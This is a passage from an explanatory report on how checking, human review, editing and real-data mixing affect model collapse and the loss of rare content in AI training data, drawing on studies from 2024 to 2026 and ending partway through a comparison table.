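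The same problem occurs in programming, where developers often check generated solutions by running tests that another model has written. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, trained a model on equally large sets of solutions that had passed between one and four tests. Requiring two tests instead of one raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Requiring more than two reduced it, and the stricter checks removed a disproportionate number of difficult problems. Some of the rejected solutions may have been right, since the model-written tests had errors and gaps.

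Hard problems were valuable training data. In a separate comparison, Gureja and colleagues required solutions to pass only 60% of their tests and varied the mix of problems. Training on data with 40% hard and 20% easy problems raised accuracy by about 6 points compared with the reverse proportions. Correctness also mattered. When the researchers held the mix of problems fixed, correct solutions made better training data than incorrect ones by about 3 points. Accepting solutions that failed a few tests helped only when the tests were thorough, because weak tests let in too many bad solutions when some failures were allowed.

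### How little outside help can be enough

Instead of dropping the questions that a model fails, developers can get outside help with them. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, prove that this help can be of very poor quality. Their procedure starts with a fixed list of questions. In each round:

1. The model makes k attempts at every question.
2. An exact check identifies the correct answers, and these go into the training data.
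3. Questions without a correct answer go to an outside source, such as people writing or correcting responses. Only a share β of its answers needs to be right, and nobody has to know which ones.
4. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

Each round of outside help supplies correct answers to at least a share β of the questions that the model failed. The next model has a reasonable chance of reproducing each of these answers in one of its k attempts. Once it does, the answer passes the check, and verified copies gradually outweigh the earlier wrong answers. The number of unsolved questions therefore shrinks by a constant factor in each round.

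Amin and colleagues prove that the final model gives wrong answers at most a share ε of the time, with high probability, if the number of rounds T is at least

ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1,

where α is the total weight that the outside answers receive in each round. The number of attempts per question, k, must also be at least (2 ln T + ln N)/β, where N is the number of questions. Suppose that there are 7,000 questions, only 10% of the outside answers are right, and the target error is 5%. If α is also 5%, then 58 rounds with 170 attempts per question are enough.

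The other assumptions are also demanding. The check must be exact and practical to run on every attempt, which is realistic for arithmetic but not for essays. The model must be able to fit its training data perfectly. The outside source must still be right at least a share β of the time when only the hardest questions are left. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people's success rate would probably fall as the easy questions disappeared, but suggest that an improving model could give people better drafts to correct.

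They tested the procedure with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The table shows the model's results on 374 programming problems after five rounds of training on those same problems.

| Training method | Success rate per attempt | Problems solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| No checking | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Correct answers only | 62.6% | 69.0% |
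| Correct answers plus outside help with failures | 69.0% | 84.0% |

The second column is closer to measuring quality and the third is closer to measuring coverage. Without checking, the success rate per attempt didn't change, but the range of problems the model could solve shrank greatly. Keeping only correct answers prevented this loss, which is good evidence for curation. It also made the model much more reliable, but on problems it could mostly solve already. Only the version with outside help substantially widened the range.

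The outside help in this experiment came from the original Gemma model, which made extra attempts at the problems the retrained model had failed. This suggests that the original model could already find the missing solutions, and that the useful contribution was choosing which problems to attempt. When the researchers spent the same effort on randomly chosen problems, the model solved 74.9% of them instead of 84%.

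Results elsewhere were more mixed. On school mathematics problems, keeping only correct answers did widen the range of problems solved within eight attempts, from 62.6% to 72.8%, and outside help raised it to 84.3%. On new programming problems, the version with outside help scored 32.8%, compared with 32.0% for the version trained only on correct answers, so the wider range on familiar problems didn't clearly carry over.

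### When checking also protects coverage

Correctness checks protect coverage most directly when the variety in the data comes from the questions and each question has one right answer. Suppose a hospital has a complete list of the drugs it uses and needs the maximum dose of each. A verifier can check the model's answers against a reliable reference book. The list then shows which drugs still have no accepted answer, and the hospital can ask a pharmacist for those doses. The list must come from outside the model, and it must keep the questions the model fails to answer correctly.

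Checking can also preserve rare content that would otherwise be lost as errors accumulate. The programming model lost its ability to solve many problems when trained on unchecked answers, but training on correct answers preserved that ability. Checking protects rare cases only if the model sometimes gets them right and the verifier recognises those correct answers.

Checking for correctness gives much weaker protection when a question has many good answers. In their theorem, Amin and colleagues count a model as perfect if it gives a correct response to every prompt, however similar the responses are. A developer could set a quota for each kind of response, as Yi and colleagues did for each digit. But recipes, for example, have no fixed set of kinds like the ten digits, so someone would have to decide which kinds to count.

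## What human reviewers notice, what they miss and how much they can read

Human reviewers have personal tastes and limited patience, unlike the programs that checked outputs for correctness. Studies show how both affect the way people judge text.

### A preference for the familiar

Repeated choices remove rare content fastest if people tend to prefer what is typical. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this preference, which they call typicality bias. They relate it to older findings in psychology, for instance that people come to like things they see often and tend to believe text that is easy to read.

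They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored model responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. From it they took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They measured how typical each response was by the average log-probability per token that a large language model gave it, so more typical responses have lower perplexity. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. A response was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the pair when its typicality minus the other's was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

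This is good evidence of a moderate bias, but the more typical of two equally correct responses may also be better in other ways, such as clarity, in which case raters were right to prefer it. In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. However, GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets, another mixed human and automated labels, and the comparison did not hold correctness fixed.

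Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the reward as r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p_0(x), where r_true is how useful the output really is, p_0 is the original model's distribution and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the ideal RLHF solution gives each output a probability proportional to

p_0(x)^(1 + α/β) e^(r_true(x)/β).

Equally useful outputs would keep their original proportions without the bias, but the bias raises the exponent on p_0 above 1, which favours whatever was already common. Suppose a model produces 90% soups, 9% breads and 1% pickles, all equally useful, and α is 0.1. Ten rounds of choosing from many candidates correspond to β = 0.1, so the exponent is 2. The ratio of soups to pickles rises from 90 to 8,100, leaving pickles with about 0.01% of the total. This α is only illustrative. The HelpSteer estimates are about 0.6, but they apply to averages per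 token, not to whole categories of content.

Collecting more judgements does not remove raters' bias towards typical outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward will contain this bias if the raters share it. It also notes that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match, so a mild preference for typical outputs might initially make those models more realistic.

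Instructions may help reviewers avoid bias. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared images with a written description and were told not to prefer an image for being common, attractive or prototypical unless the description required it. Most pairs of annotators reached moderate to substantial agreement, though people who share a bias can also agree.

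### Telling generated text from human writing

If reviewers could recognise the human text in a pool of human and generated text, they could favour it, as the detector did in the experiments by Drayson and colleagues. Most people can't tell the two apart. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-presentations and were right 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In other work, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance and rated the generated poems higher for rhythm and beauty, so a panel asked to keep the best poems might well discard the human ones.

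Expertise in the subject makes little difference to how well people recognise generated text. According to the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of generated academic texts and 64% of human ones, while 45 mental-health clinicians could not tell generated advice from experts' advice. People may take falsehood as a sign that a text was generated. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of 58.6% of fake generated news items but only 44.6% of truthful ones.

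Experience with language models makes a much larger difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed people non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications, and language models had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the generated articles, but also 52% of the human ones. Five frequent users flagged 93% of the generated articles and about 4% of the human ones, and were only slightly more confident. Over five experiments with 300 articles in all, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong once, even though some generated articles had been disguised.

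This shows that some people are very good at detecting AI-generated text, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early participant who had made almost no mistakes. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the disguised ones. The models date from 2024, and the reviewers relied heavily on words that those models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial".

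### Noticing what is missing

Reviewers can notice missing content only by reading many items, because no single item shows that something is missing. Suppose 1% of real recipes are for pickles and a generated collection has none. A reviewer who reads 30 of the generated recipes will find no pickles, but 30 randomly chosen real recipes would also include none 74% of the time. The reviewer would have to read about 300 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and about 3,000 if the missing recipes were a tenth as common, as acorn-flour recipes might be.

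Reviewers' attention may flag after a few dozen items. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to judge the origin of short news items. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, a decline they attribute to fatigue. The threshold is only a rough guide because the paper's counts are inconsistent. 1,054 participants judging a median of 12 items each would have made far more than the 2,318 judgements reported.

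Reviewers who split the reading would need to record what they saw and combine their records to notice what is missing. A hundred reviewers who read 30 recipes each will cover 3,000 between them, but none of them will have read enough to notice that acorn flour is missing.

Omissions within a single item are also hard to see. A physician editing an AI-written summary may spot an impossible dose, but must check the patient's record to discover that the summary leaves out an allergy. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, could make this worse, since a fluent draft gives the physician little reason to consult the record.

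### When reviewers use AI themselves

Some apparently human judgements may come from a model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to answer short surveys about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what they copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with researchers, and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general marketplace for small online tasks. One participant pasted an answer containing the words "Ask ChatGPT", deleted those words and submitted the rest.

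The suspected AI answers were more alike than the others. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with only one of the other participants. Six of the 16 chose Alan Turing. Answers to another open question had an average similarity of 0.54 among suspected AI users and 0.35 among everyone else, where 1 means identical in meaning.

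Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and they studied survey respondents rather than people reviewing generated data. Their percentages therefore don't apply directly to curation. But researchers recruit annotators from the same places. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotation with language-model assistance, used crowdworkers from Prolific.

The damage would depend on the task. A reviewer who asks a chatbot whether to accept an output replaces a human judgement with an automated one. One who is hired to write missing examples but pastes in generated ones adds model text where the collection most needed human writing.

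Simple precautions had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged nobody for using it. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

### Reviewers who know only part of the real data

A reviewer who knows only one kind of data may judge that kind well but distrust anything unfamiliar. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study this problem using automated verifiers in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Their motivating cases are hospitals and banks that can't pool records for privacy reasons, so each checks synthetic data against its own records.

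Qiao and colleagues analyze a model in which each round fits a bell curve to all the data so far, including the original real data. Without selection, keeping the old data prevents collapse, and with 100 new samples per round the expected variance settles at about 98% of its original value. They then add a verifier that keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, such as the average of its local data. They prove that the curve moves to the target, much as a model adopts a biased verifier's belief in the long run. They also prove that the curve's variance shrinks to zero, even though the old data remain in the pool.

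They also show that the variance after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(−ψ), where ψ is a positive number that depends on how much selection reduces the spread. This limit falls slowly but approaches zero. If ψ were 0.5, 100 times as many rounds would reduce it to a tenth. The proof assumes a single target, so a verifier with varied local data might preserve more variety than the proof predicts.

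Selection reduced the share of rare groups most clearly in a simulation with clusters of unequal size. With 500 samples per round and new data replacing old, the smallest cluster ended at 21% of the total without selection and 1% with it.

The researchers then trained image generators on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces, with the real images divided very unevenly among ten parties. In each round, a selection method chose 50,000 of 200,000 generated images to add to the pool, which did not include the original training images. The table shows some of the results after ten rounds. Lower FID and higher recall are better.

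| Selection method | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 recall | Faces FID | Faces recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 106 | 48% | 96 | 28% |
| Closest to the local average | 116 | 35% | 87 | 46% |
| Closest to a shared reference | 85 | 57% | 75 | 62% |
| Scores from all ten parties | 71 | 58% | 69 | 71% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the images closest to the local average was worse than choosing at random. On faces it was better, perhaps because faces are so similar that even a skewed sample is a useful guide. When the verifier's only reference images were airplanes, the other CIFAR-10 classes quickly declined.

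Qiao and colleagues found a similar result with text. They trained Llama-2-7B repeatedly on news summaries chosen by a verifier whose reference data covered only technology stories. On other topics, the models did worse than models trained on a random selection of summaries. The verifier was not wrong about technology, but it judged every other topic by the same standard.

The proposed solution combines the parties' knowledge without combining their records. In one version, a central server builds the shared reference by sending the same artificial data points to every party. Each party moves the points towards its own data and returns them, and the server averages the results and repeats the process. In the other version, each party scores every generated image, and each further image that suits the same party earns less credit, which stops one party's favourites from filling the collection.

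Both versions beat random choice on every measure in the table, but they can't protect content that none of the parties holds. Qiao and colleagues also warn that a biased majority could impose its bias on the shared reference. Human reviewers can't upload their memories to a server, so the nearest equivalent is probably to have reviewers with different backgrounds score the same items and to reserve some places for each reviewer's choices.

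### How much people can read

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of all pages and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In early 2026, the share was about 9% on .com sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, presumably mostly by mistake. They counted any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated), so some of the counted pages may be mostly human work.

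Suppose a developer collects a billion pages of 500 words each. If reviewers read 250 words a minute, reading every page once would take about 33 million hours, or a year's full-time work for nearly 17,000 people. If a tenth of the pages are AI-generated and the developer can identify them, reading only those would take 3.3 million hours. At $15 an hour, that would cost about $50 million, which a large company could afford.

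Careful judgement costs much more than reading. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so each judgement and written explanation took roughly four to eight minutes. At that price, five such judgements on each of 100 million generated pages would cost $1 billion, and the next round of generated data would need its own review.

Cheaper reviewers can end up costing more once their unusable work is discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. Local students cost $69 per 100 and were more accurate (80.8% against 68.5%), but the student sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

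Reviewers can read a sample instead. A random sample of 10,000 pages gives a good estimate of how many pages in the whole collection contain obvious faults, but it is much less useful for checking rare content. A subject that appears on 10,000 of the billion pages would be absent from such a sample about 90% of the time.

### Programs that imitate reviewers

People can't read every output, so developers use programs to extend a small number of human judgements to a large collection. A reward model learns from people's choices to predict which outputs they would prefer, and can then score millions of outputs that nobody has read. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that compares or grades outputs according to written instructions. Developers can check its judgements against a small set of human ones.

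These programs can work well on average. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined labelling tasks from 14 published papers and found that agreement between models and human annotators closely followed agreement among the humans. A group of 165 crowdworkers agreed with the human annotators less than the models did. For an ordinary labelling task, a model may therefore be a better substitute for a careful annotator than a hurried crowdworker.

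But agreement with people does not protect against a bias that people share. A reward model that inherits typicality bias from its human raters will apply it to every output it scores. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for deciding when a model can replace human annotators, acknowledges that shared bias limits any test that uses human labels as its reference. A model that repeats the annotators' errors will match their labels and pass.

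Judgments from several models may not be independent either. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared labels that models and people gave to YouTube replies. On the 80% of replies that were not easy to classify, the models agreed with one another more than with the people. Choosing the model with the best accuracy score did not reduce this bias.

Language-model judges also have their own biases. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) cite studies in which judges favoured longer answers, their own writing, text with low perplexity and the style typical of AI. They then tested whether preference training makes judges favour predictable writing. At successive stages of training, they had small models from two families write short stories and choose between pairs of stories by the other family.

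Training made the models' own stories more predictable, by 7% to 9% per token in one family and about 24% in the other. But when the trained models judged which of two stories was better, no model's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the most different pairs. This makes one way that typicality bias might spread less worrying, at least in small models that weren't trained specifically as judges.

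Training made the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order in which the stories appeared. It also made them unreliable at judging which story was more creative. On that question, one judge chose a version of a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. A developer who used that judge to keep unusual writing in a dataset would risk keeping nonsense as well.

### Better reviewers and more of them

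Curators don't have to rely on tired crowdworkers. Careful selection clearly helps, as the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study show, and practice may help too. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students got better at spotting AI participants in a live game after repeated exposure. But these studies measured how well people detect AI, and a reviewer who is very good at that may still prefer typical text or know only a few subjects.

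Adding reviewers corrects individual mistakes but can make a shared bias worse. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who accepts 80% of soups but only 40% of pickles, also accepts 10% of faulty recipes. If five such reviewers decide independently, the result depends on how the developer combines their votes.

| Rule for keeping a recipe | Good soups kept | Good pickles kept | Faulty recipes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
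| One reviewer accepts it | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| At least three of five accept it | 94% | 32% | 0.9% |
| At least one of five accepts it | Nearly 100% | 92% | 41% |

With one reviewer, a good pickle recipe is half as likely to survive as a good soup recipe. Majority voting lets through far fewer faulty recipes, but a good pickle recipe is then only a third as likely to survive as a good soup recipe. Keeping anything that at least one reviewer likes almost removes the bias against pickle recipes, but lets in 41% of the faulty recipes. Reviewers with different tastes would improve this trade-off if the developer let one of them overrule the others, because a recipe that looks odd to four reviewers might be familiar to the fifth.

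## Editing outputs and keeping human-written data in the mix

Unlike reviewers who only select outputs, people who edit recipes or add new ones can put acorn flour into a collection that had none.

Suppose an editor turns output x into y with probability T(y|x). The edited data then follow the distribution

p′(y) = Σ p(x) T(y|x),

where the sum runs over all outputs x. This can be positive even when the model never produces y. Adding is simpler. If a share w of the final collection is human-written and follows the distribution h, the whole collection follows (1 − w)p + wh, which contains everything in h.

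Whether editing improves coverage depends on what the editors change. Suppose ten of 1,000 generated recipes use acorn flour. An editor who only corrects oven temperatures leaves all ten, but one who thinks acorn flour is a mistake and changes it to "wheat flour" in six of them leaves four. The six edited recipes may work well, so nobody who checks them later will see a problem.

Human writing can also become more uniform when people start from a model's suggestions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. The writers weren't curating training data. They wrote the stories themselves, whereas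 an editor who starts from a complete draft would presumably keep even more of what the model wrote.

### What correction does in theory and in practice

In their theoretical case for correction, Gillman and colleagues define a correction of strength γ as replacing the model's distribution p with

(p + γp*)/(1 + γ),

where p* is the distribution of the best model that the chosen type of model allows. With γ = 1, half of the corrected data effectively comes from p*. If the current model never writes pickle recipes but the best model would write them 1% of the time, they make up 0.5% of the corrected data.

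Each round trains the model on the original real data plus λ corrected outputs for every real item. If the best model matches reality exactly, the proof requires λ to be below (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), where γ is the strength of correction. This limit is one synthetic item for every two real ones without correction, and it approaches one for one as correction becomes perfect. Correction also speeds up recovery from errors. Ignoring the errors that each round adds, a round with λ = 0.4 leaves up to 67% of the previous round's error without correction, but at most 33% with γ = 1. After five rounds, up to 13% of the initial error remains without correction, compared with up to 0.4% with γ = 1.

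This result is strong, but it depends heavily on how correction is defined. Gillman and colleagues point out that adding fresh human data is a special case of their correction. The theorem therefore shows that a model stays close to the best distribution if something keeps supplying samples from that distribution. A person who fixes faults in individual outputs supplies such samples only under further conditions.

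Their experiments used two very different correctors. In the first experiment, a model generated handwritten digits, and the corrector replaced each one with the nearest of 16 typical versions of that digit, each an average of similar real images. The researchers trained the model for 50 rounds on 12,000 real images and up to 18,000 corrected ones. Many digits became illegible without correction, but with it they remained clear and FID improved.

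But the corrected images contained at most 160 different pictures, 16 for each of the ten digits. An eight with an unusual loop would have become one of 16 average eights. Any wider variety in the training data had to come from the 12,000 real images kept in every round. A human editor working the same way would replace each output with the closest of a small set of standard examples.

The second, gentler corrector had a simulated body imitate each generated human movement as closely as physics allowed. This would lift a foot that had sunk through the floor but preserve the general form of an unusual movement that a real person could make. In one test, the researchers trained a model on 64 real movements and 64 synthetic ones per round for 50 rounds. The measures of realism and diversity drifted away from their proper values without correction, but the corrected model did about as well as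 one that continued to train on the real movements alone.

Correction therefore removed most of the harm from the synthetic movements, but it was not clearly better than leaving them out. The real data again stayed in every round, so the experiment doesn't show how well the corrector would have worked without it. Gillman and colleagues used a program to make the corrections because they doubt that people could fix mistakes by hand at the scale of modern datasets.

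### Editing human text instead of generated text

A language model can also make small changes to human writing. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, call this token-level editing. The model calculates the probability of each token in a human text given the ones before it. If the probability is at least 99%, the method draws a new token from the model's eight most likely choices. It leaves every other token unchanged.

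The method protects unusual wording because it can only replace tokens that the model gives a very high probability. In the biomedical texts that Zhu and colleagues examined, about 35% of tokens had a probability below 10%, so none of these could change. Only 27% had a probability of 90% or more. Most tokens above the threshold should also stay the same, since resampling would return the original token at least 99% of the time. Followed exactly as described, the procedure would change fewer than three tokens in 1,000, although their example has more changes than that.

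They also prove that editing limits the error in a linear regression model. When each round replaces all the data with generated data, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. With editing, it never exceeds twice the error after the first round. But the proof assumes that no data point changes more than once, so it doesn't cover a long-running process that keeps editing the same texts.

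The edited text was slightly better for training. When the researchers continued training a small model on biomedical text, its average score on five tests was 38.8% with the original text and 40.9% with the edited text. For a larger model, the scores were 56.0% and 56.5%. These tests cover tasks such as answering medical questions, so they don't measure whether the models retained rare content. The main argument that editing preserves coverage is that it changes so little of the text.

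In a separate comparison, replacing tokens with a probability of 10% or less led to a lower average score (35.7%) than replacing near-certain ones (38.7%). But 38.7% is no better than the score for unedited text in the main experiment, so it is uncertain whether editing predictable tokens helps. The harm from editing unusual tokens is easier to believe, and it is more relevant to human review because people who edit for style usually change whatever looks odd and leave predictable phrases alone.

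### Replacing old data or adding to it

The best-known experiments on model collapse replaced the real data with generated data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers are more likely to keep their old data and add new data to it. The paper compares the two approaches without any curation.

For text, the researchers trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, and a new model trained on that collection alone or on everything so far, including the original stories. Models trained only on the latest collection got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story, while those trained on everything stayed as good as before or improved slightly. When the researchers replaced the real stories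 with a growing supply of purely synthetic ones, models still got worse, though more slowly, so having more data didn't fully explain the difference.

The explanation is clearest in linear regression. If each round adds a batch of equal size, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the pool. Its random error therefore adds about 1/i² as much to the model's squared error as it would if the batch were the whole dataset. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the error stays below a fixed limit. With a growing but purely synthetic dataset, the contributions fall only as 1/i, and their sum grows without limit.

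Accumulation also helps preserve rare content. Suppose one of 1,000 real recipes uses acorn flour. If 1,000 generated recipes replace them, there is a 37% chance that acorn flour disappears permanently. If the developer adds the generated recipes instead, the original stays in the pool, and a later model can still learn from it. Its share may still fall sharply, to one recipe in 10,000 after nine generated batches with no acorn flour.

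The experiments are less reassuring about the tail than the error scores suggest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" stories were synthetic and may never have included much of the tail of human writing. In an experiment with photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that the model no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. The training data in every round included the real photographs, some of which showed people wearing glasses.

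Accumulation also weakens the effect of reviewers' preferences, but again doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of soup and bread, ten rounds of choosing from many candidates raised bread's share from 50% to 99.9%. If the developer keeps all earlier data and adds a curated batch the size of the original dataset in each round, bread's share of the pool after ten rounds is only 78%. Bread's share keeps rising after that, though ever more slowly, because the real recipes make up a shrinking share of the pool.

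### How much real data is enough?

Developers can avoid this dilution by fixing the share of real data. Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied models that train in each round on the original data and the latest model's outputs. They proved that training remains stable when synthetic data makes up less than a third of the total, if the first model is close to the best possible model and the best possible model closely matches the real data. Ferbach and colleagues later extended the proof to larger synthetic shares. The limit depends on how closely the best possible model matches the real data, and if the match is close enough, any fixed share of real data is enough.

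Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, appear to contradict this. They find that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Giving the real data more weight doesn't generally help either, unless the weighting removes nearly all of the synthetic data. They also find that collapse is generally worse in larger models when the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data.

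Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a process avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit, however many rounds it runs. *Strong Model Collapse* also counts a lasting loss compared with training on real data. Suppose human-written bread recipes give an average baking time of 30 minutes, but a model's recipes average 27. If a tenth of the training recipes come from the model, the overall average will be 29.7 minutes. Adding more recipes in the same proportions won't remove that error, though this mixture alone won't make it grow.

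So both results can be right. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating too much synthetic data produces a worse final model than using only real data. A developer who has enough real data could therefore be making a mistake by adding generated data, even if the model doesn't collapse.

The theoretical results also depend on assumptions about the model. *When Models Don’t Collapse* studies what happens when developers gradually add synthetic data to the original set. Under standard statistical assumptions, this process can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly.

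The most striking claim is that one real data point per round can be enough. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, study exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes lists of category shares. The paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. In each round, a model trains on M of its own outputs and m items from an outside distribution q. Without outside data, ordinary training eventually reaches a state that it can't leave, such as one in which every recipe is a soup. With outside data, the model's parameters θ can instead keep fluctuating, and in the long run their probability is proportional to

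e^(−2m D(q‖θ)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outside data and the model. This holds when M is large, and M doesn't appear in the formula. A single outside item can therefore prevent permanent collapse even if the model generates a million items per round.

However, rare content can still be absent most of the time even when permanent collapse is prevented. For a list of category shares, the formula implies that the long-run share of a category whose real share is q follows a beta distribution with parameters 2mq and 2m(1 − q). Suppose acorn-flour recipes make up 1 in 1,000 real recipes, and each round's training data consists of 1,000 generated recipes and one new real one. A real acorn-flour recipe arrives only once in 1,000 rounds on average, and the acorn-flour recipes generated from it usually disappear soon afterwards. The formula implies that the collection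 contains no acorn-flour recipes in about 99% of rounds.

The developer would have to add more than 500 real recipes per round before zero stopped being the most likely share for acorn flour. With 5,000, its share would typically be within about a third of its real value, assuming the model generates many more recipes than that. The amount of real data needed depends on the rarest content the developer wants to keep, and content ten times as rare would require ten times as many real recipes.

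King's College London's press release about the work, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), says that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they say that the effect depends on the model and the outside data, and that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the one they analyse. The press release also reports similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but tests on larger networks are still to come.

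### Mixing real data with curated outputs

None of these results includes reviewers. Ferbach and colleagues add them by mixing one part real data with λ parts curated outputs in every round:

p_{t+1}(x) = [p_real(x) + λ p_t(x) H(x)]/(1 + λ).

Here H(x) is the factor by which people's choices among K candidates raise or lower the frequency of output x. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the first model matches the real data and people like some outputs more than others, the average of e^r in every later round is higher than in the real data by at least a fixed amount. People therefore still get more of what they like than they would from the real data alone.

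They also prove that the model can't move too far from the real data. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then

D(p_t‖p_real) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)).

With four candidates, as on Midjourney, λ must be below 1/3, so curated images must make up less than a quarter of the training data. The proof limits how common any output can become. If a tenth of the data is curated, λ is 1/9, and no output can become more than 1.5 times as frequent as in the real data, which limits the divergence to ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

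This limit gives almost no protection to the tail. If a model drops content that makes up a share s of real content and keeps everything else in proportion, the divergence is −ln(1 − s). For acorn-flour recipes, which make up 1 in 1,000, that is only 0.001. A model could drop a third of all real content and still meet the limit of 0.41. The divergence averages over what the model produces, so dropped content affects it only by slightly raising the shares of everything else.

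Fortunately, the mixture formula itself gives a much better guarantee. The curated part can't be negative, so

p_{t+1}(x) ≥ p_real(x)/(1 + λ).

Every kind of content keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its real frequency, where λ is the ratio of curated to real data. This minimum is 90% if a tenth of the training data is curated, and 50% if half is. It holds for any number of candidates and rounds, and for any reviewers, even malicious ones, because reviewers can't change the real data.

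For example, suppose 1% of real recipes are for pickles, and people choosing among four candidate recipes like pickles half as much as everything else. With only curated data, the share of pickle recipes would approach zero. If half of the data is real, the share settles at about 0.7%, or at 0.5% if people never choose pickles.

The guarantee concerns expected frequencies, so sampling can still remove rare content. If each round's training data includes 500 real recipes drawn at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them uses acorn flour. A new draw in the next round might bring it back. Reusing the same 500 recipes would preserve whatever they contain but permanently exclude everything else. The model can also fail to learn rare content that is in its data, as apparently happened with the face generator and glasses. Under accumulation, the guarantee weakens every round because the share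 of real data keeps falling.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the mixture on CIFAR-10 with λ = 1/2, so a third of the training data was curated. The reward was again the classifier's confidence. This time the ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, and FID varied much less than with curated images alone. The average reward rose before levelling off, and precision improved.

This is the most encouraging result for a combination of review and real data. It is unclear whether the theorem about divergence applies to this run, because λ = 1/2 meets its condition only when people choose between two candidates, and the paper doesn't give the number of candidates. The simpler guarantee does apply. Two-thirds of the training data was real and each class makes up 10% of the real images, so each class had to make up at least 6.7% of the expected training data, whatever the classifier preferred. Much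 of the balance between the classes therefore comes from the share of real data, and the guarantee would have been the same if the selection had been random.

### Separating review from human-written data

To find out how much reviewers and human-written data each contribute to a pipeline's success, a developer has to compare four versions: one with both, one with only reviewers, one with only human-written data, and one with neither. The main experiments on mixing human-written and AI-generated data each left out at least one of these versions.

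| Experiment | Synthetic only, no review | Synthetic only, with review | Mixed with real data, no review | Mixed with real data, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, text, molecules and faces | Yes | No | Yes | No |
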